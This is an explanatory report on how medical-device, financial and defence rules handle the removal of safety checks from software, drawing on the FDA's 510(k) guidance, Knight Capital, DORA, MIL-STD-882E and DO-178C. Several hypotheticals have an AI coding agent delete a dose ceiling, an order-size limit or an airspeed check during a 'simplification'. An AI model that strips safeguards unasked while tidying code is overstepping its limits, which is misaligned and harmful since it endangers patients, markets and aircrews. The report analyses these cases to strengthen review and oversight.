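Manufacturers that sell devices in the United States must also follow the FDA's quality system rule, Part 820. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains that a revised version took effect on 2 February 2026. The revision replaced most of the old text with an international standard, ISO 13485:2016. FDA inspectors switched to a new inspection process the same day, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*.

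Under ISO 13485, a manufacturer has to review, verify, approve and, where appropriate, validate a design change before putting it into effect. The review must consider how the change affects the results of risk management. Deleting a check requires these steps even if the manufacturer describes it as a tidy-up. In its 2017 guidance, the FDA says it considers every bug fix, patch or "tweak" a design change, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

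That guidance cites sections of the old rule, but its advice on software changes probably still holds, because the FDA describes the new requirements as substantially similar overall and still lists the guidance as final.

### When the FDA has to see the change

Most infusion pumps reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The 2017 guidance, which isn't binding, turns this test into a series of questions. The answers for the ceiling would be roughly as follows, assuming that the risk file lists it:

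| Question | Answer for the deleted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | No |
| Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | No |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device did not effectively control? | Arguably no, because the cleared pump had the ceiling |
| Does it create, require or modify a control for a risk of serious harm? | Yes, so the pump probably needs a new 510(k) |
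| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications tied to the device's intended use? | Possibly, since the FDA's examples include delivery rate and limits of operation |

The fourth question matters most here. None of the FDA's five examples for it simply deletes a check, but two involving a surgical robot are close. The robot stops moving if its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. In one example, the manufacturer lets the tip of the instrument travel further before the robot stops, because of too many false alarms. The manufacturer's own analysis finds the wider limit safe, but the change still needs a new 510(k) because it alters a risk control. In the other example, the manufacturer improves the calculation and keeps the original limit on movement, so the answer to the fourth question is no.

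The pump maker might claim that its deletion resembles the improved calculation, because the screen still blocks every dose above 100 micrograms. That claim might succeed if the specification bars users from ordering more than 100 micrograms an hour. It fails if the specification bars the motor from ever running faster than 5 millilitres an hour, whatever the source of the order. The wider robot limit seems the better comparison, because the deletion gives up a safeguard and the improved calculation didn't.

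A coding agent that regenerates a function might draw more regulatory scrutiny than a developer who deletes two lines from it. The FDA says that minor changes to make code easier to maintain are unlikely to need a new 510(k), while a significant rewrite probably does. It adds that completely rewriting a core algorithm, such as the motor control algorithm of an infusion pump, may require one even if the performance claims stay the same.

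If the manufacturer decides it doesn't need a new 510(k), it must document the change and should keep its analysis on file. When it makes later changes, it should compare the device with the version the FDA last cleared, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. When the manufacturer adds the import feature, this comparison should reveal that the pump no longer has its ceiling.

But the same comparison could mislead a hurried assessor. A new risk may not require a new 510(k) if a control in the cleared device already deals with it. The assessor might find the ceiling in the cleared version's file and conclude that it will stop orders in the wrong unit, without checking whether the ceiling is still in the code.

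### If nobody listed the ceiling as a risk control

Suppose a coding assistant added the ceiling without being asked, and nobody entered it in the risk file. The file for an infusion pump would almost certainly list overdose as a hazard, but it might list only the input screen as the control.

The developer submits a change request to simplify the dose function, and the manufacturer approves it. Deleting the ceiling doesn't interfere with the screen, which is the only listed control. It doesn't seem to introduce a new cause of overdose either, because every order still comes through the screen. The manufacturer concludes that it doesn't need a new 510(k) and files its analysis, so the ceiling is removed even though everyone followed the procedure.

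Following the rules is more likely to reveal the risk from the import feature, because the feature bypasses the screen, which the file does list. The risk analysis for that change should show that the pump needs another control before it accepts orders from the prescribing system. The patient is in danger only if this second analysis fails too.

Listing a check protects it only for the purposes somebody wrote down. Suppose the file lists the ceiling as a guard against typing errors. Once the screen blocks those errors, the file appears to support deleting the ceiling, even though the ceiling also protects against orders that arrive from elsewhere in the wrong unit. The Therac-20's interlocks also had an unrecorded purpose.

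Leveson and Turner also warn that a company may do less if it thinks that following standards fulfils its responsibilities. Before merging AI-written code, a manufacturer could go further by examining every condition that can stop or limit the motor. It would enter each condition in the risk file or record why it isn't a risk control, and it could keep the details in a decision record.

### Does the manufacturer have to validate its coding assistant?

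Validating a tool means producing evidence that it does its intended job. The FDA issued guidance on this, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025), in September 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026 with a version that refers to the new quality rule. The guidance covers software used to make devices or run a quality system, such as a program that controls the temperature of a production process. The current version covers AI tools used for those purposes. It gives no recommendations on validating software that is part of a device, such as the pump maker's AI-written pump code.

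Whether the coding assistant itself needs validation is less clear. The FDA's nearest example is a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find errors. A developer uses it while writing software for a quality system and removes all its content before the software goes into use. The FDA says that quality system requirements don't apply to the debugger, though the manufacturer should make a proportionate effort to ensure that it works. A coding assistant also helps a developer write software, but its output stays in the product, so the example doesn't settle the question. When the 2025 version appeared, Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the agency had not addressed some concerns about validating certain kinds of software or tools.

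The guidance is more helpful for tools that manage changes. If a manufacturer's quality system relies on an automatic flag for deleted checks, the manufacturer has to validate the flag. The validation could be fairly light, because the FDA says automated change control generally doesn't pose a high process risk. But the FDA generally considers software high-risk if it determines whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review. An AI reviewer that approved pump changes without human review would come close to that description, although the FDA had production in mind.

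Validating a coding assistant would provide little evidence that a particular edit is correct, because the same request can produce different code each time. The manufacturer would still have to verify each edit.

### Have regulators addressed AI-written device code?

As of October 2026, neither the FDA nor the European notified bodies (the organisations that assess devices for the EU market) appear to have published guidance specifically on device code written by AI. No published edition of IEC 62304 covers it either. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) lists AI guidance among the proposals in the draft second edition, but a manufacturer can't use a draft instead of the published standard to claim conformity.

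Regulators have published much more about AI inside a device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, than about AI that writes a device's code. MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)* (2025), for example, explains how the EU's device rules fit with its AI Act. The pump contains no AI, even if an AI tool wrote all its code. BioT's *Vibe coding in medical devices*, from a company that sells software to device makers, says that AI-written code is still conventional software under IEC 62304.

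BSI (2025), a notified body, quotes the existing EU rule that manufacturers must develop device software in line with the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. The rule is general enough to cover AI-suggested code, because it makes no exception for code that a person didn't write.

Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that AI-written code can meet the FDA's requirements because compliance depends on the evidence about the code, not on who wrote it. Innolitics has a commercial interest in this view because it helps companies obtain clearance, but the argument is consistent with the rules above. Its figures are less relevant because they count devices that use AI (963 of the 2,589 software devices cleared since 2016) and don't show how many contain AI-written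 code.

Innolitics also says that the FDA never sees the code, only the documents that describe it. If so, when a ceiling listed in the risk file is missing from the code, the agency can find out only through a test result or an inspection. The manufacturer has to make sure that the file and the code agree.

### The European product liability directive

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A patient injured by a defective pump can therefore claim compensation from the company responsible for the software without proving the company was careless.

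The directive makes software makers' records more important in court, though it doesn't tell them which records to keep. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

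The risk file, the change request and any saved AI session could become evidence about the deleted ceiling. A note saying "removed because the input screen makes it redundant" might help the patient's lawyer, since it shows that the company knew what the pump's safety depended on. A company that wrote less down to avoid this would struggle to show that it had analysed the change, and the device rules require that analysis.

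People can generally bring claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A pump maker that wants to rely on its reasons for removing a check should keep a record of them for at least that long.

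## What do the rules for financial software require when a check is changed?

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The failure began when someone moved a safety check, although no AI was involved.

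The check was in a router, a program that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent orders for 100 at a time, it would stop after ten trades, but without the count it would keep sending orders until somebody intervened.

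Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the count of filled shares to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. As a result, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was full. Knight didn't retest it, and nobody noticed the fault because the feature wasn't in use.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

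When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer tracked how much of each order had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but didn't pass this information to the router. The trades averaged about 1,500 a second.

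Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. This made it worse, because those servers still had the old code, and the flag now switched on Power Peg there too.

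The 2005 change resembles the deletion of the infusion pump's ceiling. Whoever moved the count presumably thought that Power Peg would never run again, and for seven years it didn't. But the case also supports deleting unused code, because the flag could not have restarted Power Peg if Knight had deleted it in 2003. Keeping old code is a poor precaution if its safety checks have stopped working.

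The SEC thought that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing count, and that a simple double-check of the 2012 installation could have prevented the incident. The second seems more realistic, since few teams keep testing features they have abandoned.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss. The case was the first under the market access rule, according to the SEC's announcement (2013).

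### Deleting an order-size limit in the United States

Suppose that another broker's router refuses any order for more than 50,000 shares. A coding agent deletes this limit while simplifying the router, and the developer accepts the edit because the order-entry screen already refuses larger orders. This hypothetical broker would have to follow real rules.

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange. The SEC adopted it in 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). As the SEC explains in the Knight order, the rule requires controls that are reasonably designed to block:

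- orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital threshold set in advance.

The law therefore requires a limit on order size. The rule doesn't protect any particular line of code, though, so the broker could delete one limit if another did the same job.

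The order-entry screen probably wouldn't be an adequate replacement. Knight had controls at earlier stages, including its customer interface and order management system, but the SEC still found a violation because Knight lacked adequate controls immediately before orders left the router. Earlier controls can't stop bad orders that the router itself creates. The pump's input screen had a similar weakness.

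A limit on order size alone would probably not have prevented Knight's losses either. Its 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, which suggests the individual orders were small. Knight needed a limit on the total, or a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

It did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop new orders. The monitoring tool relied on people to watch it and didn't display the limits. Similarly, if a coding agent replaces the 50,000-share refusal with a warning in a log, the broker still has a limit but may no longer have the control that the rule requires.

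The rule also requires a written description of the controls, which becomes inaccurate as soon as the agent deletes the limit. The broker must review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule, as the SEC explains in its guide. If the agent deletes the limit the day after a review, almost a year could pass before the next one.

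But a broker can't just wait for the review. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule's general duty to manage risk partly because it lacked procedures for installing new code in an orderly way. A broker that lets an agent delete a required limit without anyone noticing might face the same criticism.

In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, says the chief executive's certificate is based on periodic testing of these controls. A test would expose the deletion only if it sent an order for 50,001 shares to the router, bypassing the order-entry screen.

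### Who may change trading software?

FINRA also points firms to two notices on algorithmic trading, in which a program decides when and how to trade. A 2015 notice gives guidance on supervising this kind of trading. A 2016 notice announced that people involved in designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic trading strategies would have to register.

Registration at least identifies a responsible person, which is useful when an AI agent writes the code. But a firm could argue that deleting a size limit in a router isn't a significant modification of a trading strategy, because the limit isn't part of one. A registered person, like a senior engineer, may also not know why this router has its own limit.

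The European Union's 2017 technical standards on algorithmic trading require firms to set maximum order values and volumes, among other controls. They also require someone designated by senior management to review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it. Deleting the size limit in the example should count as material, but a reviewer could easily miss that when the deletion is part of a "router simplification".

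### Change control under the Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every software change in a controlled way, but it doesn't list the checks that trading software needs, as the market access rule does.

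Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets out more detailed rules under the act, requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it. A developer who asks an agent to simplify the router therefore can't approve the result.

The detailed rules also require the firm to identify how a change could affect its existing security measures. This comes close to requiring the firm to explain what a deleted check was for. But a firm may think of security as protection against attackers, and an order-size limit mainly protects against mistakes. The firm could then conclude in good faith that removing the limit does not affect security.

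These duties don't depend on whether a person or an AI tool wrote the change. On 18 December 2025, Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published guidance on managing technology risks from AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*. Its main message, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), is that firms should bring AI systems fully into their existing governance, testing and supplier controls. The guidance is expressly non-binding, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*, so the binding duties are still those in DORA.

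### Checks that no rule names

Many useful checks in financial software are not on any regulator's list. One is a sanity check on a price feed, which might have stopped the liquidations at Moonwell.

Another is a rounding guard in a ledger. Suppose a bank divides a $100 charge equally among three accounts. Each pays $33.33, which adds up to $99.99, a cent short. The guard blocks the entries until they add up to $100. A developer who sees it firing over a single cent may well delete it, but a bank that makes 200,000 such divisions a day would then lose track of $2,000 daily.

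The market access rule mentions neither check. It might still cover the first one at a broker, because a wrong price can lead to erroneous orders. In October 2011 Knight's trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to generate live price quotes, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with a few specific fixes, including a new checklist item. The SEC later criticised Knight for preventing only an exact repeat of the problem, and noted that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. A regulator can use a general duty to criticise a firm for lacking a check that no rule mentions, though in this case the SEC did so only after a later, much larger loss.

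The rounding guard has less protection. The market access rule doesn't apply because a bank's ledger doesn't send orders to an exchange. In the EU, DORA's change process would cover the deletion, but the bank decides how closely to examine it. Publicly traded American companies have a general legal duty to keep accurate books, which makes the missing money a problem but doesn't specifically require them to keep the guard.

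A bank should rank checks by possible harm, as in the review procedure described earlier, so that it covers both an order-size limit and the rounding guard. If it ranked them by whether a regulation mentions them, it might require three signatures to change the limit but let an agent delete the guard during a routine tidy-up.

### The American model risk guidance

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how American banks should manage the risks of their statistical models. It is often called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents they rescinded.

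The replacement guidance doesn't cover coding assistants or agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Coding tools would fit the guidance poorly anyway, since they produce code and the guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates.

The new guidance covers neither an AI agent that deletes the order-size limit nor the limit itself. It excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and "refuse any order above 50,000 shares" is such a rule. The guidance isn't enforceable even where it does apply, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

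Banks still have to manage these risks in other ways. A footnote in the guidance, quoted in the software vendor Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands*, leaves the controls for excluded tools to a bank's own risk management and governance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar point on 1 May 2026, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

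### What supervisors have said about AI-written code

In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) reviewed selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees. It found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining the controls that firms use to manage changes and releases (APRA's 2026 letter to the industry, quoted in The Nightly's *Banks warned by Australian Prudential Regulation Authority to lift their game*). He et al. found a similar strain at the software company they studied.

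APRA also expects robust security testing of AI-generated code, according to Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter*. But a security test might not detect that an order-size limit or rounding guard has been removed, because removing either one doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way in.

American supervisors have concentrated on AI that acts for a bank, such as an agent that makes payments. On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the federal government's new name for AI. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. Examiners may consider how much damage an AI system could do, how independently it acts and how well people oversee it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

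It is unclear where a coding assistant fits in this scheme. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives the OCC's example of a simple agent that can initiate transactions, which might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A coding assistant also produces internal drafts, so a bank might classify it as low-risk. But if its draft removes a limit from a payment system, it could do as much harm as a faulty payment agent. A bank would avoid this mistake by classifying the tool according to the code it is allowed to change.

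Other American initiatives are similarly general. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions that examiners may ask about AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners may request a bank's list of approved tools and records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*. These could show that a bank uses a coding agent, but probably not that the agent removed a check. The FDIC has asked for comments on how its technology examinations can distinguish unsafe adoption of new tools from properly controlled experiments (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

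In October 2026, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Those plans would help a bank recover from a faulty change but wouldn't help a reviewer catch it. British and Asian supervisors don't seem to have publicly addressed AI-written code as directly as APRA has.

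Large banks also seem to have published little about how they review such code, and outsiders couldn't easily verify a bank's description of its own process. APRA's findings are more useful here because APRA is a supervisor that questioned several large firms, though its letter doesn't measure how often faulty changes got through.

### Does approving a change mean understanding it?

None of these rules ensures that the person who approves a change understands it. In March 2012, five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the required certificate. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, rather than that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC found that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had already signed supporting statements with a similar error, and all nine signatories believed that Knight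 complied.

Even a correctly worded certificate would have rested on the same reviews, which didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Reviewers can't find a missing check that way, because it isn't on the list. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

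The signature still gives a senior person a reason to ask questions and gives the regulator someone to hold responsible. DORA's requirement for independent approval also brings in a second person, who may know something the author doesn't. But an independent approver can repeat the author's reasoning about the order-entry screen, just as the pump's reviewer did.

The OCC framework addresses the problem more directly. For riskier uses of AI, examiners may ask whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe. The framework also refers to keeping records that let a bank reconstruct significant AI actions (National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*). The examiners' question about oversight is more useful before a change goes live, but the framework isn't binding, and it isn't clear that examiners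 will apply it to code review.

Without waiting for a regulator to ask, a broker could require the person approving the router change to state the largest order that can now reach the exchange and what would stop the router from sending the same order a thousand times. The approver should not sign off on the change without being able to answer both questions.

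## What do the rules for defence software require when a check is changed?

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport aircraft crashed near Seville during a test flight, killing four of the six crew. AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015) reports that, according to Airbus, the engine-control software was installed incorrectly during production. After lift-off, only one of the four engines responded to the throttles.

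*Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes extracts, seen by Reuters, from a confidential report that Spanish military investigators completed in 2017. The first attempt to install the software failed and wiped data that three engines needed, and the next attempt didn't restore it. The pilots had no warning before take-off. According to a safety document quoted in the forum thread *Missing calibration parameters on 3 engines, detected after getting airborne*, the first possible warning was at 400 feet. So the aircraft could apparently detect the missing data, but not in time to prevent take-off.

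The check was missing, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had removed it. In October 2014 the engine makers had warned Airbus and the European aviation safety regulator in writing that installation errors could erase engine data, possibly without alerting technicians before take-off. The investigators found the response to this warning inadequate. The warning concerned human error and the actual failure was technical, but a check before take-off that the data was present should have caught either.

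Airbus and the engine makers each claimed authority over the installation, partly because they disagreed about whether civil or military rules applied, so it is unclear who was responsible for the hazard. It is also hard to know how much the missing warning contributed to the crash, because Airbus attributes the crash to several factors and the full report isn't public.

### An invented example: the airspeed check

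A pilot needs large rudder movements at low speed, but the same movements at high speed could break the aircraft's tail. In this invented example, a military transport has a function that limits the rudder more tightly as airspeed rises. In flight, the function first tests the airspeed reading, in knots:

```
if speed < 60 or speed > 400:
    speed = last_good_speed
```

A coding assistant writes a range check that stops a faulty reading of zero from allowing full rudder movement in fast flight, and nobody records why the check is there. The computer that supplies the reading already rejects values outside the range, so the check can't fire at present, and a developer deletes it.

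### How MIL-STD-882E sets the level of scrutiny

The American military's system safety standard is MIL-STD-882E. LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools, quotes its explanation that engineers can't estimate software reliability in the same way as hardware reliability. The standard therefore combines the severity of a possible accident with the software's degree of control. The result is an index from 1, which demands the most work, to 5. This table comes from conference slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association:

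| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" here means that nothing can intervene in time if the software goes wrong. "Influential" software only provides information that people use to make decisions.

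Losing the tail would be catastrophic, and the crew couldn't react in time, so the rudder function gets index 1. The team must analyse the function's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. An identical range check in a program that prints maintenance reports might get index 4, which requires only safety-specific testing.

The index applies to a function, not to individual lines, so it determines how closely the team examines the deletion but not whether to allow it. If the team skips the work required for index 1, the standard treats the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal request for someone to accept the risk. A person with authority therefore makes the decision, but only if somebody recognises that the tidying affects safety.

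Deleting a check can also change the index. Suppose the worst possible accident were critical rather than catastrophic, and the team had rated the function semi-autonomous because an independent safeguard could step in. Removing that safeguard would change the index from 2 to 1. If the worst accident were catastrophic, the index would stay at 1 even though the aircraft had lost a safeguard. A check inside the same function probably wouldn't count as an independent safeguard.

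Replacing the check with a warning to the crew would also be a less preferred option under the standard, which ranks engineered safety features above warnings, and warnings above procedures and training.

### How DO-178C can encourage the deletion

Many military aircraft programmes use DO-178C, a civil aviation standard published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. The rudder function would be Level A.

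DO-178C requires engineers to be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each part of the code back to a requirement. If the function were required to ignore airspeeds outside 60 to 400 knots, deleting the check would leave that requirement without code and make its test fail. But the AI-written check doesn't trace back to any requirement, so it was already a problem before anyone deleted it.

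The tests reveal the same problem. DO-178C requires teams to measure coverage, which it calls structural coverage, using tests written from the requirements. The strictest form, for Level A, is called modified condition/decision coverage. It requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome independently. For the airspeed check, the minimum tests could be:

| Level | What the tests must show | Airspeeds that would do it |
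|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement runs | 500 |
| B | Every decision also comes out both true and false | 200 and 500 |
| A | Each condition also affects the decision independently | 50, 200 and 500 |

If someone deleted only `speed < 60 or`, the tests at 200 and 500 knots would still pass, but the extra test required at Level A, at 50 knots, would fail.

But if no requirement mentions the range check, testers have no reason to include 50 or 500, and the coverage report will show that the second line never ran. The team has to find out why, instead of just inventing a test that runs the line. A test or a requirement may be missing, the code may be deliberately inactive in this version, or it may not belong there at all.

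Deleting the check is the easiest option, because removing two lines fixes both the traceability and the coverage. Keeping the check means writing a requirement, having safety engineers assess it and adding tests. An engineer with a deadline could easily conclude that the standard requires the deletion. The restriction is sensible, because forgotten code can be dangerous, as it was at Knight Capital.

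But a guard that can't fire isn't necessarily dead code under DO-178C, whose definition excludes defensive programming structures that make software more robust. So before deleting the airspeed check, engineers need to establish what would happen if the computer supplying the airspeed failed or sent a wrong value. They also need to know whether the aircraft's safety assessment relies on the rudder function to reject impossible readings, and whether another aircraft will use the function with a different source of airspeed data.

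If the check is needed, the team can write a derived requirement, one that arises during software development rather than directly from a higher-level requirement. Under DO-178C, the team should give the reason for a derived requirement and pass the requirement to the people assessing the aircraft's safety. Of the medical, financial and defence rules, this probably comes closest to requiring a written rationale for a check.

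Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority describes a process in which engineers normally identify hazards first, then develop derived requirements to reduce them. With an AI-written check, the code comes first and someone has to look for the hazard afterwards. A coding agent can quickly write a requirement such as "the software shall reject airspeeds outside 60 to 400 knots", which completes the trace even if nobody has identified a hazard or confirmed the limits. Safety engineers should ask how those limits were chosen.

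For some objectives, DO-178C also requires someone other than the developer to do the verification. This applies to 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A but only 5 of the 62 at Level C. The standard predates coding agents, but presumably, as under DORA, a developer who prompts an agent can't also be the independent reviewer.

### Can a team qualify its AI tool?

DO-330, a companion standard, explains how to qualify a software tool, which means producing enough evidence to rely on its output without the usual verification. A team needs to qualify a tool only if it wants to skip, reduce or automate work that DO-178C requires.

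The requirements are strictest for a tool whose output becomes part of the flight software, because the tool could introduce an error. For Level A software, the evidence of how the tool was developed must be roughly as rigorous as the evidence for the aircraft's software. It would be hard to qualify a large language model to this standard, since nobody can trace its behaviour to requirements in the way DO-330 expects. There doesn't seem to be a public example of anyone qualifying one as a source of flight code.

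A team can use an unqualified AI tool, but it has to review and test the output as fully as code from a person, because it has no accepted evidence that the tool avoids any particular kind of mistake. If an agent has rewritten the rudder function, reviewers need to compare the whole function with its requirements, because the deleted check won't be among the lines the agent wrote.

An AI reviewer also needs qualification if its approval replaces a required human review. The requirements are less strict because a reviewing tool can miss an error but can't introduce one into the aircraft's software. If people still do the full review, the team can use the AI reviewer as an extra check without qualifying it. This would comply with the rules, but automation bias might still lead people to rely on the tool.

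### The British standards

The United Kingdom has two main standards that apply to defence software, both from the Ministry of Defence. Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), covers safety management for whole systems. Defence Standard 00-055, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), covers the design integrity of software and other programmable parts.

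According to Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, Britain's defence ministry declared its separate software standard, 00-55, obsolete in 2005 and expected 00-056 to give the necessary guidance. Several attempts to provide that guidance failed, and people kept downloading the obsolete standard, so the ministry decided to reissue it.

The British approach relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. If no requirement mentioned the airspeed check, the American paperwork might still be in order after its deletion. Under the British standards, the question would be whether the safety case still holds. If part of the case is that the rudder can't respond to an impossible airspeed, the contractor must show what now prevents it from doing so. If the case covers only the computer that supplies the airspeed, the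 deletion could go unnoticed, just as the removal of the pump's ceiling could when the risk file listed only the input screen.

The standards also cover checks that only report a problem. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022) quotes a definition from 00-056 under which a safety requirement can contribute to the safety of a system or to "the evidence of the safety of the system". A line of code that only logs impossible airspeeds could therefore serve a safety requirement.

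### AI coding tools in the American military

The clearest official rules on AI-written defence code come from the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September 2026. It encourages using AI in software development but requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. It classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", which is similar to how DO-178C treats an unqualified tool's output. Development teams remain fully accountable, and Harper (2026) suggests in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

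Whether the approval rule applies depends partly on who deletes the airspeed check. If an AI agent deletes it, the rule applies, provided someone has identified the rudder function as safety-critical. According to NDIA, MIL-STD-882E uses "safety-critical" for anything whose failure could have catastrophic or critical consequences. If a developer deletes the AI-written check by hand, the approval rule doesn't apply because the change isn't AI-generated, but the ordinary safety standards still do.

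The instruction also requires a record of the AI models and versions used to generate or test software. That record could help a team find other code from a faulty model, but it wouldn't show why the check was there.

A working group led by the department's chief information officer gives more detailed advice in Code.mil's *Play*, its guidance on AI workflows. The guidance defines six levels of autonomy, and teams choose a level for each task. At level 0 the AI only gives advice, at level 2 it proposes a diff, and at level 4 it can open a pull request but not merge it. The guidance recommends levels 1 and 2 for general use and bars most teams from level 5, where the AI can merge or deploy without approval. A developer should escalate if a suggested change affects authentication, encryption or mission-critical code.

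This is a sensible way to limit what an agent does by itself, but one of its defaults depends on how sensitive the data is, which is the wrong measure for safety checks. Teams should start at levels 0 and 1 if their data reaches a certain Impact Level, the department's rating of how much protection data on a cloud system needs. But a function that uses harmless data can still break an aircraft. The instruction to escalate mission-critical changes helps, though a developer who thinks a check is clutter may not see the change as mission-critical. Code.mil also warns that human review becomes "compliance theater" if reviewers can't keep up with the volume of AI output, which is consistent with what He and colleagues found at a software company.

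It is harder to find out how widely the department's programmers use these tools. In February 2026 the department invited companies to offer coding assistants and agents for tens of thousands of developers, noting that its workforce lacked standard access to them. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* reports that the products had to identify AI-generated code. A contract-tracking site's summary of the Department of Defense's *Call for Solution* (2026) says the department later cancelled the request. The summary gives no reason and doesn't show that individual programmes stopped using such tools.

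Contractors have published little that outsiders can verify. GDIT, one of the larger ones, says in marketing material that AI tools can produce huge amounts of code and that human protocols and reviews are important for trusted software. The material doesn't describe what GDIT's reviewers do when an agent deletes a check. The British Ministry of Defence doesn't seem to have published a rule on AI-written code comparable to the American instruction.

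### Office software and flight software

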